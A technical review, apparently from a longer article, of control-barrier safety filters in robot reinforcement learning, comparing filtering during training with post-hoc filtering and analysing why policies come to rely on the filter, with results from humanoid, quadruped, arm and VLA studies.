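Because PPO adds noise to its proposals during training, the penalty weight still has some effect even with the filter running. Yang and colleagues deploy the average proposal, without the noise. During training, a proposal below the limit reduces the robot's speed, whereas one above it only incurs the penalty. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the best average under the squared penalty is about 0.49 m/s at w = 1 and 0.38 m/s at w = 10. At w = 1, the policy would therefore exceed the limit once the filter was removed.

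A designer can also change the training loss instead of the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a loss that pulls each proposed action towards its filtered version and computes the gradient through the filter. The policy then gets the direction of the correction directly and does not have to learn it from differences in reward.

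A poorly chosen penalty can also have little effect. *BarrierFormer* (2026) re-implements the Caltech method as a baseline and deducts 10 times the amount by which h is below zero. A working filter keeps h from going below zero, so this penalty would almost never apply while the filter is on, and the policy would learn much as it would with the filter alone. The baseline also keeps the filter on after training, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of removing the filter.

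Penalizing interventions also doesn't require removing the filter. The drone study *Safety Filtering While Training* penalized interventions and kept its predictive filter on during evaluation, according to the survey of related methods in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026).

### The navigation ablation

Yang and colleagues tested the combination on a point robot that crosses a square room to a goal without hitting circular obstacles or the walls. The start, goal and obstacles are placed at random, but the start is always safe. They trained four policies for 1,500 steps in 4,096 parallel environments: one with both the filter and the barrier term, one with only the filter, one with only the barrier term, and a *nominal* policy with neither. They measured how often each policy reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments.

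| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The filter-only policy's performance fell by 60 percentage points when the team switched the filter off, leaving it worse than the nominal policy, which had never had a filter. Adding the penalty prevented most of that drop. This is the team's main evidence that a policy can learn to work without its filter, and the 54-point difference between the two filter-trained policies is far too large to come from sampling error.

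Even so, switching off the filter raised the combined policy's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. By success rate alone, keeping the filter is the best choice in the table, and with the filter on, the penalty made almost no difference. The case for removing the filter therefore depends on it working worse on a real robot than it did here, where it had the exact position of every obstacle.

The table also shows that the filter contributed little to the policy the team wants to deploy. With no filter at test time, the combined method beat the penalty-only method by 0.8 points. If the test environments were independent draws, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 1.5-point deficit to a 3.1-point advantage for the combined method.

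The weights may explain why the results are so close. Progress towards the goal earns 20 points a step at top speed, and the linear part of the barrier term deducts 100 points per unit of excess speed. Unless the top speed was below 0.2 in the task's units, the penalty outweighed the gain from going too fast. In the one-step model, a linear penalty that heavy puts the best proposal at the limit with or without a filter. The team reports only one weight. Testing several would show whether the filter makes the result less sensitive to w, as the model predicts.

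The gap grew when the team added random noise to the robot's velocity at every step, with a standard deviation of 20% of the top speed. The penalty-only policy dropped from 91.9% to 87.6%, while the combined policy without its filter dropped only from 92.7% to 91.7%. The resulting 4.1-point gap has a standard error of about 1.4, so the choice of test environments is unlikely to account for all of it. With its filter, the combined policy stayed at 99.0%.

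Variation between training runs might still explain the 4.1-point difference. PPO can produce noticeably different policies from different random seeds, and Yang and colleagues do not say how many times they trained each policy. They describe the noise as part of training but count four trained policies and twelve tested configurations, so it is unclear whether they retrained every policy with the noise. If they did, the difference is between two additional training runs and includes the random variation in each.

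The experiment also added noise only to the robot's motion, and gave both the policy and the filter the true position throughout. Yet the team argues against a filter on the robot because position estimates are unreliable. They could easily have added noise to the measured distances to see whether the filter still scored 99%.

Apart from these success rates, the filter's clearest benefits came during training, when both policies trained with it learned faster than the other two and avoided safety violations. A collision in simulation wastes only computer time, so avoiding violations would matter more on a physical robot. Faster learning could be very useful for a humanoid, which needs far more training than a point robot.

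Filtering may also have a drawback that these tests would miss. A policy that trains behind a working filter spends almost no time outside the safe set, so it gets little practice at returning. If a shove or a bad estimate pushes the robot over the boundary after the filter is removed, the policy must act in states it has rarely seen. A policy trained with only the penalty crosses the boundary often in early training and can learn to recover.

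### Fading the filter out

A policy can also be trained to work without its filter by gradually weakening the filter. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) compared this with two simpler methods on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle. The robot drove at a fixed 0.2 m/s in a square arena 1.5 m wide, and the policy controlled only how fast it turned. The filter activated when the robot came within 0.45 m of the obstacle's centre, about 5 cm short of contact, and could slow the robot as well as turn it.

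The reward was harsher than usual. The robot gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for colliding, but a collision did not end the run. A robot that drove into the obstacle could therefore stay there and keep losing points, much as a real robot might get stuck and keep damaging itself. The team trained every method with SAC for 5 million steps, using ten random seeds.

The first method ran the filter at full strength throughout training, with no penalty for triggering it. The second never changed the robot's actions, but was meant to deduct reward near the obstacle in proportion to the difference between the policy's action and the filter's. In the third, *CBF Decay*, the robot executed a weighted average of the two actions, and the filter's weight fell steadily to zero by the end of training.

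The filter-trained policy reached the goal reliably after about 1 million training steps when the filter was on at test time, but it drove through the obstacle when the filter was off. Its critic assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle when the goal lay beyond it. By the end of training, the CBF Decay policy performed close to the maximum with or without the filter. Plain SAC and the penalty-only method never learned to reach the goal.

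Yang and colleagues obtained 91.9% with a penalty alone, and the penalty-only method probably failed here because the task reward was different. Their point robot earned reward for any progress, whereas this robot earned nothing until it reached a goal with a radius of 5 cm. An early policy that explores at random incurs penalties long before it reaches the goal. There may also be a simpler explanation. The formula in the paper adds the difference between the two actions to the reward instead of subtracting it. This is presumably a misprint, but if the code has the same sign, the method rewarded the behaviour it was supposed to discourage.

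If the result is sound, it suggests that a filter in training matters most when the task reward is sparse, because it keeps the robot safe long enough to find the goal, and it shows that a policy can learn to do without its filter even when interventions aren't penalized. As the filter fades, the policy's mistakes begin to cause collisions, and the policy learns from the ordinary collision penalty. At 1 million steps, the critic's values were nearly identical to those of the filter-trained policy, and they became negative inside the obstacle only later.

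The robot therefore has to crash to learn, which rules the method out for training on hardware that can break. However, crashing gives the policy experience that it would not get with a full-strength filter. Guerrier and colleagues observed the robot driving out of the obstacle after a collision and continuing to the goal, although they had not trained the policy separately to recover. They did not test a full-strength filter with an intervention penalty, so their results do not show whether fading the filter works better than the Caltech method.

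They also ran the policies without a filter on a physical four-wheeled robot, from ten starting positions that all faced the obstacle. The paths closely matched those in simulation, including the filter-trained policy's path through the obstacle. A motion-capture system supplied the robot's position, so this trial also avoided the sensing problems that motivate removing the filter.

### Obstacles and stairs on the G1

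The humanoid trials by Yang and colleagues included real sensing. Their policy ran 50 times a second on the G1, without further training after simulation.

For the obstacle task, a depth camera on the robot produced a point cloud, and a program grouped the points into cylinders. The team commanded walking velocities that would have taken the robot into the obstacles. The robot deviated from the commands and walked around the obstacles, with no filter between the policy and the motors.

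This shows that the policy learned to put safety ahead of the command and that the skill transferred to a real robot with a real camera. It is less informative about the training method, because a nominal walking policy is rewarded for following the command and has no reason to avoid an obstacle in its way. A policy could beat that baseline without being trained with both a filter and a penalty. A stronger baseline would be the same nominal policy with a barrier filter on its velocity commands. Zhang and colleagues used that combination as a baseline for the G1 in simulation, and it did well when they tuned the gain. It would have needed only the camera data that the robot already had, and a trial against it would have directly tested whether noisy estimates are as bad for a filter as the Caltech team believes.

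It is also hard to tell how much the filter did in this part of the training. The barrier condition limits the robot's body velocity, while the policy outputs joint angles. The paper gives the full barrier reward for the task but does not explain how a corrected body velocity becomes corrected joint angles. In the stair task, the Jacobian provides that link.

The team tested the stair policy on several staircases:

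- wooden pallets with risers of 0.14 m and treads of 0.30 m, as the second half of the obstacle course
- high indoor stairs with risers of 0.30 m
- rough concrete stairs outdoors, with risers of 0.14 m and treads of 0.33 m
- smoother outdoor stairs, with risers of 0.15 m and treads of 0.40 m

The robot climbed all of them without seeing the steps. It used *proprioception*, the measurements of its own joints and motion, to determine when a step began and how high to lift its feet. During training, only the critic received a height map of the ground around the robot, and the robot did not need the map afterwards. On the high stairs, the robot caught its feet on the riser and stumbled under the nominal policy, but went up and down successfully under the policy from the combined method.

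That comparison changes several things at once. Besides the filter and the barrier term, the team changed the foot-clearance reward so that the target height depended on the stair in front of the robot, and added a penalty for force on the swinging foot. The barrier for this task limits only how fast the foot moves forward towards the next riser and does not require the foot to go up. To climb a 0.30 m step, the robot has to lift its foot unusually high. The new clearance reward encourages this, so it alone could account for much of the improvement.

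Repeating the navigation task's four-way comparison on the humanoid would have separated these effects, but the team did not do so. They also do not report the number of attempts or the success rate for any hardware trial. The trials show that a policy trained this way can climb stairs and avoid obstacles without a filter, but the evidence that the filter and the penalty each contribute comes from a point robot in a simulated room.

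## The case for adding the filter only after training

A designer has to know the constraint before training a policy through a filter. The G1 learned to clear stair risers because the Caltech team wrote a barrier function for risers. If its owner later wants it to keep away from a glass table, that training doesn't help. With post-hoc filtering, the owner can write a barrier function for the table without changing the network.

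### The modularity argument

Supporters of post-hoc filtering treat the policy and the filter as modules that engineers can build, test and replace independently. They argue mainly that many constraints appear only after training. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to train a walking policy for every situation in which the robot might hit something.

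Retraining also takes more resources as policies grow. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, argue that training safety into a large robot model takes carefully labelled data and a lot of computation, and often produces a preference for safe behaviour instead of a hard limit. Someone who downloads a published network may not have the data or the simulator used to train it.

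Learning algorithms are good at exploiting errors in their environment, which includes the filter if it runs during training. Suppose a filter represents a forbidden strip of floor as a row of circles with a gap between two of them, and the simulator doesn't penalize entering the strip. A policy rewarded for reaching the far side quickly can learn to cross at the gap every time. A policy trained without the filter has no reason to head for the gap, though it may still cross there by accident. However, if the simulator did penalize entering the strip, a policy trained with the filter could learn to avoid the gap, and adding the filter only after training gives up that advantage.

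Finally, one filter can serve many policies. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* by putting the same kind of filter behind two unrelated policies, one for an arm and one for a humanoid.

### Joint limits on an arm and a humanoid

Both policies output target joint angles, which a standard controller turns into motor torques. The filter then solves a quadratic program for the joint accelerations that best reproduce those torques within the robot's limits on joint angle, joint speed and torque. It also keeps the robot's body parts from colliding with each other.

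A motor cannot change a joint's speed instantly, so the filter cannot simply choose dh/dt. In its simplest setting, the team's condition amounts to applying the barrier condition twice. Let h be the angle left before the joint reaches its limit, and define

g = dh/dt + α h

The filter requires dg/dt ≥ −α g, which expands to

d²h/dt² + 2α dh/dt + α² h ≥ 0

This constraint is linear in the acceleration, so it fits into a quadratic program. With α at 5 per second, a joint that is 0.2 radians from its limit and moving towards it at 0.5 radians per second may keep its speed but not increase it. At 0.1 radians and the same speed, it must decelerate by at least 2.5 radians per second squared.

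The team tested the filter on a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm running a published reaching policy trained without safety constraints. On ordinary reaches between two targets 200 mm apart, the filter changed the hand's deviation from its usual path by less than 0.5 mm. The team then replaced the reference posture used in training with the manufacturer's default. The policy alone drove a joint past its limit, which made the arm shut itself down, but adding the filter kept the joint within its limit.

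The humanoid was a Unitree H1 whose walking policy had already had a form of safety training, which ended runs at random when the robot broke a limit. The filter kept those limits and added others on joint speed and on collisions between other body parts. In runs of about a minute on the real robot, violations fell 92%, from 10.04 per second to 0.80.

That figure overstates how useful the filter was. Excessive torque accounted for 8.97 of the 10.04 violations per second, and simply capping each motor's torque would have removed those. Joint-speed violations fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second, and they rose to 1.32 with a second version of the filter, which was designed to match the policy's accelerations instead of its torques. Both versions eliminated all violations in simulation, so the remaining ones probably come from differences between the real robot and the model.

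The filter also did not help the humanoid stay upright. In 200 simulated trials at a high commanded speed, every filtered run ended in a fall. The median run lasted 3.10 seconds with the filter and 2.59 seconds without it, but the unfiltered runs ended as soon as the robot broke a limit. When Muraccioli and colleagues let the unfiltered policy continue past broken limits, it lasted about as long as the filtered one.

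### Shield-Loco: choosing where the feet land

Shirwatkar and colleagues filter what goes into the policy instead of what comes out. Their four-legged Unitree Go2 runs a policy that takes desired footholds as input and outputs target joint angles 50 times a second. A simple planner supplies the footholds and ignores obstacles. The filter is a model predictive safety filter, and it corrects the footholds in five steps:

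1. It simulates the next five planned footsteps in a full physics simulator, with the policy controlling the simulated legs.
2. If no foot comes too close to an obstacle and no body part touches one, it passes the next planned foothold to the policy unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it generates 512 random variations of the footstep sequence, moves any foothold that lies on an obstacle to a nearby free spot, and simulates all the variations in parallel.
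4. It scores each variation by the walking reward, minus penalties for collisions and for feet near obstacles, plus a learned estimate of the reward after the fifth step.
5. It averages the variations, giving higher scores more weight, and repeats the search around the average. After three rounds, it sends the first foothold to the policy and starts again from the robot's new state.

A sequence with score S gets the weight exp((S − S_max)/T), where S_max is the best score in the batch and T is a constant called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a sequence that scores 2 points below the best gets 14% of the best sequence's weight. Lowering the temperature keeps the average closer to the best sequence but narrows the search. One version of the filter runs several searches at different temperatures and swaps sequences between them, so that a search stuck on a poor solution can escape.

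The filter updates its plan only about three times a second. The robot keeps walking between updates because a foothold is a target that the policy works towards over many control steps. Filtering the input also suits a policy that will not be retrained, because a corrected foothold is still the kind of input the policy was trained on, and the policy still works out the joint movements itself.

The team tested the filter in simulation on a floor cluttered with objects such as phones, packages and cables. The robot was in contact with an obstacle for about 30 time steps on average, fewer than with either a barrier filter or a filter based on a numerically computed safe set. Both of those filters modelled the robot as a unicycle, a point that drives forwards and turns but cannot step over a cable. The comparison therefore shows the weakness of that simplified model more than any weakness of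 barrier functions.

Increasing the search from three rounds to six in the multi-temperature version reduced violations in the planned footsteps from 9.1 to 6.5, but increased actual violations from 28.6 to 45.8. Each plan took 639 milliseconds instead of 259, so the robot had often moved on by the time the plan was ready. Most of the remaining violations came from legs swinging through the air and from extra steps the policy took between footholds. A filter on footholds cannot prevent these, and the team suggests fine-tuning the policy to reduce them.

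On a real Go2 connected by cable to an external computer, the filter moved footholds into gaps between objects and steered the robot around a box and some poles. The team says all hardware runs succeeded but doesn't say how many there were. The filter must be given the obstacles' shapes and positions in advance. It also has no safety guarantee, because it relies on penalties and a random search.

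### Barrier filters for vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action* (VLA) model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. These models are expensive to train, and users give them new tasks in places their developers never saw, so they are natural candidates for a filter added after training. Two filters from 2026 were tested on the VLA model π0.5, using simulated tabletop tasks from the SafeLIBERO benchmark in which the robot must also avoid an obstacle.

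Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, protects the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm by covering them with five ellipsoids. A separate vision-language model names the object to avoid, a detector finds it in the camera images, and the program fits another ellipsoid around it. An image tracker moves this ellipsoid when the object moves. Each of the robot's ellipsoids has its own h, based on its separation from the object's ellipsoid, and a single quadratic program enforces all five barrier conditions with the smallest change to the commanded hand motion. Solving it takes about 2 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor.

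The main test averaged six conditions, five with a moving hazard and one with a stationary hazard. An episode counted as a collision if the hazard was displaced by more than 1 mm. The filter cut the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27%, while task success went from 62.93% to 61.38%. The small change in task success hides a large change in how episodes ended, which can be worked out from the published rates:

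| Outcome | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, no collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |
| Task completed, collision | 33.58% | 10.95% |
| Task failed, no collision | 5.03% | 22.30% |
| Task failed, collision | 32.04% | 16.32% |

The share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without a collision rose by 21 percentage points, but the share in which it avoided the hazard and failed the task also rose, by 17 points. A physical SO-101 arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 filtered episodes and 11 of 16 unfiltered ones. It completed the task in 11 of the filtered episodes and 13 of the unfiltered ones. When the quadratic program has no solution, Agarwal's filter executes the original action, so the robot has no protection at those moments.

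Park and colleagues' filter protects only the robot's hand and stops the robot if it can't find a safe action. It uses π0.5's attention, the internal weights that link an action to parts of the image, to identify the object the robot is reaching for, and treats everything else as an obstacle. Averaged over the team's twelve test conditions, the collision rate fell from 80% to 27%, and task success rose from 61% to 69%.

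A filter can raise task success when the policy is far from optimal. Here, obstacles stood near the target or in the arm's path, so hitting one probably often spoiled the task. The gain did not extend to the longest tasks, where average success fell from 56% to 43%. This may be because a longer task gives the filter more chances to push the robot into a position from which the policy can't finish.

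### What a fixed policy cannot learn

The smallest correction to the current action can be a bad choice for the rest of the task. Suppose a point robot proposes to move at 1.0 m/s straight towards a goal, with a round pillar in the way. The gradient of h points directly back at the robot, so the filter slows it to a halt in front of the pillar without adding any sideways motion. Moving sideways at 1.0 m/s would get the robot around the pillar, but that changes the proposed velocity by 1.4 m/s, while stopping changes it by only 1.0 m/s. A policy trained through the filter could learn to propose the sidestep, because waiting at the pillar earns no reward for progress.

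The filter also puts the robot in states that were absent from the policy's training. In Agarwal's system, π0.5 outputs ten actions at a time, enough for half a second, and cannot respond to a correction until the next batch. On a humanoid, a correction can also disturb the robot's balance. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* describes a simulated robot that bent sharply forward and raised a knee after a filter corrected its torso position. The policy had not been trained with such corrections, and it had to recover while the filter was also correcting the robot's hand.

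The same team measured the effect on a real G1 that had to reach past a basketball. Starting from TWIST2, a method for training policies to copy reference motions, they trained one policy without the filter and fine-tuned another with it. With the filter on for both, the policy trained without it thrashed so violently that operators had to stop the robot in 5 of 10 trials. They didn't have to stop the fine-tuned policy in any.

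### Lifting a bag without spilling it

A filter can also keep a robot safe by preventing it from completing its task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, using a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The arm ran a diffusion policy, a network that produces actions by gradually refining random noise. The policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations.

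It is hard to write a formula for how close a bag is to spilling, so the team learned a measure of it from camera images labelled as spilled or not spilled. One network compressed each image into a list of numbers and learned to predict how those numbers change when the robot acts. A second network, the safety critic, estimated how safe the robot could remain after a given action. An override filter used this estimate to switch to a learned fallback policy whenever the proposed action looked unsafe.

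The smoother filter used a barrier condition instead. Leaving out a small safety margin, it accepts an action u in state s only if

Q(s, u) ≥ (1 − η) Q(s, u_safe)

Here Q is the safety critic's estimate, u_safe is the fallback policy's action, and η sets how much safety the robot may give up in one step. The filter samples thousands of actions, rejects those that fail the condition, and picks the remaining action closest to the proposal. If none pass, it uses the fallback. The team ran 60 trials with each setup, 20 from each of three starting positions.

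| Filter | Spilled | Safe but not lifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Override | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier condition, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier condition, smoothed classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The override filter prevented every spill, but the success rate did not improve. Replacing it with a barrier condition made no difference until the team also changed how the network learned what counts as a spill. An ordinary classifier scores all safe states almost the same, and its score drops suddenly at a spill. The critic trained on those scores therefore rates nearly all actions as equally safe until it is too late for a small correction. The team added a training term that makes the score fall gradually between safe and spilled examples, so the filter can compare actions earlier.

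The critic also had to learn from a task-oriented policy's actions. When it learned only from the cautious fallback policy, its estimates were poor for the actions the filter had to evaluate. In a simpler test with a scripted lift, leaving out the task-oriented data led to erratic motion and spills in 20% of trials. This weakens the claim that one filter can serve any policy, because a learned filter may be unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently from its training data.

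Even the smoother filter often failed from one starting position, where the diffusion policy sometimes chose a safe grasp and sometimes an unsafe one. With this filter, the robot lifted the bag in 40% of those trials and stalled in the other 60%. With the override filter, it lifted the bag in 5%. Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter sometimes pushed the policy into states unlike those in its demonstrations, and that this lowered its success rate.

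### When to leave the policy alone

Post-hoc filtering works best when the filter rarely has to intervene. The filter did not hurt the Kinova arm's performance on ordinary reaches because they stayed within the arm's limits, and it protected the arm when a changed setup pushed it past them. Post-hoc filtering is also a good choice when a stalled robot is only an inconvenience and someone can restart the task. A developer can check both conditions before retraining by running the policy with the filter and counting the interventions and the runs that end safely but unfinished.

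A policy fine-tuned with the filter doesn't necessarily need retraining for each new obstacle, which weakens one argument for adding the filter only after training. The fine-tuning method tested on the G1 gives the policy a short description of the nearest constraint, including which changes to its action would move the robot away from that constraint. The policy can use the same type of description for obstacles of different shapes. But fine-tuning requires access to the network and a suitable simulator, which users of a published model may not have.

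Fine-tuning can also make the policy worse at its original task. The team repeated the basketball test with a second policy, SONIC, which never needed an emergency stop, with or without filter-aware fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the time SONIC spent in violation from 7.64% to 5.24% but raised its average position error from 5.45 cm to 12.17 cm. The team suspects the error rose partly because SONIC receives no measurement of its position in the room. For a task that needs accurate movement, adding the filter to the original SONIC could be better. With TWIST2, fine-tuning cut violation time from 46.85% to 8.13% and also reduced the position error, so there was little reason to keep the original policy.

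## Why policies come to lean on the filter

The CBF-RL policy trained with only a filter reached its goal in 98.8% of test runs with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. Such a policy is *leaning on the filter*, meaning it proposes unsafe actions because the filter has always corrected them. This behaviour develops, even though no reward term encourages it, because the filter removes the information that would have taught the policy to stay within the limit by itself.

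### How exploration noise pushes a policy past the limit

The robot 0.20 m from the wall, with a barrier gain of 2 per second, may approach at no more than 0.4 m/s. During training, PPO draws each proposed speed u at random from a bell curve around an average m, and then shifts m towards the draws that earned more than expected. In its basic form, each draw shifts m in proportion to

(R − R̄) · (u − m) / 0.1²

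where R is the reward for that draw, R̄ is the average reward, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. Let the reward be the executed speed. If m is 1.0 m/s, the limit is six standard deviations below the average, so practically every draw exceeds it. The robot moves at 0.4 m/s each time, R always equals R̄, and m stays where it is. The policy gets no sign that it is proposing more than twice the permitted speed.

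Closer to the limit there is a signal, but it points the wrong way. The slope of the expected reward is

dE[R]/dm = P(u < 0.4)

because raising m makes the robot faster only on draws below the limit. A probability is never negative, so on average the update never lowers m.

| Average proposal | Average executed speed | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.292 m/s | 0.84 |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.360 m/s | 0.50 |
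| 0.5 m/s | 0.392 m/s | 0.16 |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.399 m/s | 0.02 |
| 0.7 m/s | 0.400 m/s | 0.001 |

A policy whose average command equals the speed limit loses a tenth of its speed to its own noise, because the filter reduces fast commands to the limit but doesn't raise slow ones. Raising the average command to 0.6 m/s recovers nearly all of that loss, because the filter then reduces most commands to the limit. Relying on the filter therefore earns more reward during training. If the filter is turned off and the average command stays at 0.6 m/s, the robot hits the wall after a third of a second.

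The filter also makes the habit hard to unlearn. If the task changed so that a slower approach earned more reward, the slope would change sign but keep the same size. A policy averaging 0.7 m/s would then get about a thousandth of the correction it would get without the filter.

### Differentiating through the filter

Engineers can try to restore the signal by making the filter part of the network. The projection becomes the last layer of the policy, called a *differentiable filter layer*, and the training program computes how the executed action changes with the proposal. It can then evaluate the critic at the executed action and backpropagate the critic's gradient through the layer to the rest of the network.

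For a single barrier condition, the closed-form filter gives this derivative directly. While the filter is intervening,

∂v/∂u = I − n nᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and n is the gradient of h scaled to length 1. This matrix removes the component along n and keeps everything perpendicular to it. In the wall example, n points straight away from the wall, so the matrix multiplies changes in the approach speed by 0 and changes in the sideways speed by 1.

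Suppose the policy proposes moving at 1.0 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it, and the critic's gradient favours a slower approach and faster sideways motion. Only the sideways part of the gradient reaches the policy network, because the filter is correcting the approach speed. If the robot is in a corner and the filter is correcting its motion towards both walls, none of the gradient reaches the network.

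Markgraf and colleagues compare using a filter layer with treating the filter as part of the environment. When the filter is part of the environment, errors in the critic can restore some of the signal. With a filter layer, the zero in the gradient comes from the geometry of the projection, so neither more data nor a different critic can remove it. In their experiments, this problem harmed policies with a filter layer more than those with the filter in the environment. After they added remedies to both, the filter layer matched or beat the other approach in a range of tasks.

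One remedy is a loss on the distance between the proposed and executed actions, but it accounts only for the current correction. An intervention penalty in the reward also makes the policy avoid actions that lead to later interventions. To get the same effect with a filter layer, Markgraf and colleagues train a second critic that predicts the sum of future penalties. In their illustration, 50 updates with the distance loss moved the action only to the boundary of the safe region, while the second critic gave a result very similar to that of a reward penalty.

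For some algorithms, it makes no difference whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both approaches produce identical updates for A2C, a simple relative of PPO. A2C learns the value of each state rather than of each action, and updates the policy using the probability of the proposed action. Neither quantity depends on how the filter is treated. PPO uses the same two quantities, so the reasoning seems to apply to it too, although the proof doesn't cover it. A filter layer alone is therefore unlikely to stop the PPO policies common on legged robots from leaning on the filter.

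### Which action to store

After each step, a learning algorithm stores the state, an action, the reward and the next state. With a filter, the stored action can be either the one the policy proposed or the one the filter returned. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists four ways to fill in this record, and the choice affects what the policy learns about proposing 1.0 m/s in the wall example.

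| Stored record | What the learner can infer | Suitable algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, task reward | 1.0 m/s is as good as 0.4 m/s | on-policy and off-policy |
| Proposed action, task reward minus a penalty | 1.0 m/s is worse than 0.4 m/s | on-policy and off-policy |
| Executed action, task reward | what 0.4 m/s earns, but nothing about 1.0 m/s | off-policy |
| Executed action with the task reward, and proposed action with the penalty | what 0.4 m/s earns, and that 1.0 m/s is worse | off-policy |

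An *on-policy* algorithm such as PPO learns only from actions drawn from its current policy. If the average is 1.0 m/s and the noise is 0.1 m/s, that policy would almost never draw 0.4 m/s. Storing the executed action makes the term (u − m)/0.1² equal to −60, whereas a typical draw gives about 10 in either direction. A run that goes better than expected then pulls the average hard towards 0.4 m/s, and one that goes worse pushes it equally hard away. Because every run executed the same 0.4 m/s, these pushes cancel on average, leaving no useful push towards safety, only noise several times larger than usual.

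*Off-policy* algorithms such as SAC can learn from actions that another controller chose. If the filter reduces a proposed 1.0 m/s to 0.4 m/s and the executed action is recorded, the critic learns the correct value of 0.4 m/s, and the algorithm can learn from the filter's choice as it would from an expert's. However, the critic gets no data on the outcome of proposing 1.0 m/s. It has to extrapolate to estimate that value, and if its estimate is too high, the policy will keep proposing 1.0 m/s.

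Because projection moves every unsafe proposal to the boundary of the safe region, the learner tries boundary actions far more often than those inside. It therefore learns little about how the robot in the wall example would perform at 0.1 or 0.2 m/s, whichever action the algorithm stores.

The survey tested all four records on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five algorithms, including PPO and SAC, with ten random seeds each. Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest return and the fewest interventions, and beat the average of the unfiltered baselines. Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with filters that replace the action outright, especially with PPO. Replacement may do worse because it usually changes the action more, which makes the executed action even less likely to have come from the policy. The survey recommends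 using the penalty wherever possible and storing the executed action only with off-policy algorithms.

A constant penalty was enough to improve results in these tasks, but other tasks may need careful tuning, according to the survey. Both test problems had few dimensions. The benchmark measured interventions with the filter on, so it does not show how the policies would behave without it.

### Blending instead of switching

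An override filter blocks the signal more completely than projection. If it stops the robot whenever the proposal is unsafe, neither the proposed approach speed nor the proposed sideways speed has any effect. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces two problems to this switch to a different controller. Differentiating through the switch gives no gradient, and treating it as part of the environment leads to action aliasing. The sudden change of controller near the boundary also makes the critic's estimates less reliable.

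Their alternative, called AutoSafe, gradually mixes the learned action with that of a fallback controller:

v = (1 − b) u + b u_safe

Here u_safe is the fallback's action and b is a blending weight between 0 and 1. It depends on a safety margin d, which is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its edge:

b = (e^{p(1−d)} − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The number p sets how sharply the weight rises, and a small network learns p alongside the policy. At a margin of 0.4, for example, b is 0.26 if p is 3 and 0.09 if p is 6. A larger p therefore leaves the policy in control for longer.

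If the fallback is a complete stop and b is 0.26, a proposal of 1.0 m/s becomes 0.74 m/s and one of 0.5 m/s becomes 0.37 m/s. Different proposals now have different results, and the gradient reaches the policy at 74% of its normal strength. The blend also shrinks the exploration noise by the same factor, so the robot tries fewer extreme actions as it gets closer to danger.

Blending alone doesn't guarantee safety, because a blend that gives an unsafe proposal 74% of the weight can still be unsafe. AutoSafe therefore sets b to 1 when its monitor detects an imminent violation, which gives the fallback full control and makes the gradient zero again. The method makes this happen less often by slowing the robot earlier.

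Cao and colleagues studied the learning problem on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The fallback controller always steered the cart to position 0, while the learned policy had to take it to 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m. With a hard switch to the fallback, interventions became less frequent at first. For the 0.1 and 0.2 m targets, which conflicted with the fallback, their frequency levelled off after about 20,000 steps and the critic's error rose sharply. When the policy's action was blended with the fallback's instead, the fallback's share kept shrinking.

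They also compared several methods on four simulated tasks, training each with five seeds. The table gives the mean return for four of the methods, with the mean number of violations in brackets. The hard switch and AutoSafe used the same kind of fallback.

| Task | SAC, no filter | Hard switch | Barrier filter | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 478.6 (74.4) | 384.5 (0) | 448.2 (43.8) | 477.7 (0) |
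| Blood glucose control | −155.0 (24.4) | −124.0 (0) | −143.4 (13.4) | −131.2 (0) |
| Quadrotor | 0.6 (2,437) | 17.5 (50) | 132.4 (877) | 740.8 (0) |
| Four-legged robot | 601.5 (1,896) | 1,880.5 (0.2) | 12.9 (17,502) | 2,015.2 (0) |

The quadrotor results support blending most strongly. On the four-legged robot, the advantage over the hard switch is small compared with the variation between seeds (standard deviation 758 for AutoSafe and 462 for the switch). The barrier filter allowed thousands of violations, which a filter with a valid barrier function and an accurate model would not do, so its results are weak evidence about barrier filters in general.

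Either of two differences between blending and switching could explain the quadrotor result. AutoSafe preserves the gradient, and it also starts to intervene earlier, which keeps the robot away from the boundary where learning is hardest.

AutoSafe also doesn't stop a policy from depending on the safety mechanism. To move the robot at 0.4 m/s with a blending weight of 0.26, a policy has to propose 0.54 m/s. Without the blend, the robot would move at the full 0.54 m/s. The method therefore suits designers who keep the mechanism on the robot. Cao and colleagues kept it when they trained a physical cart-pole, although the fallback's share declined over three runs.

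### The drone that could not fly without its filter

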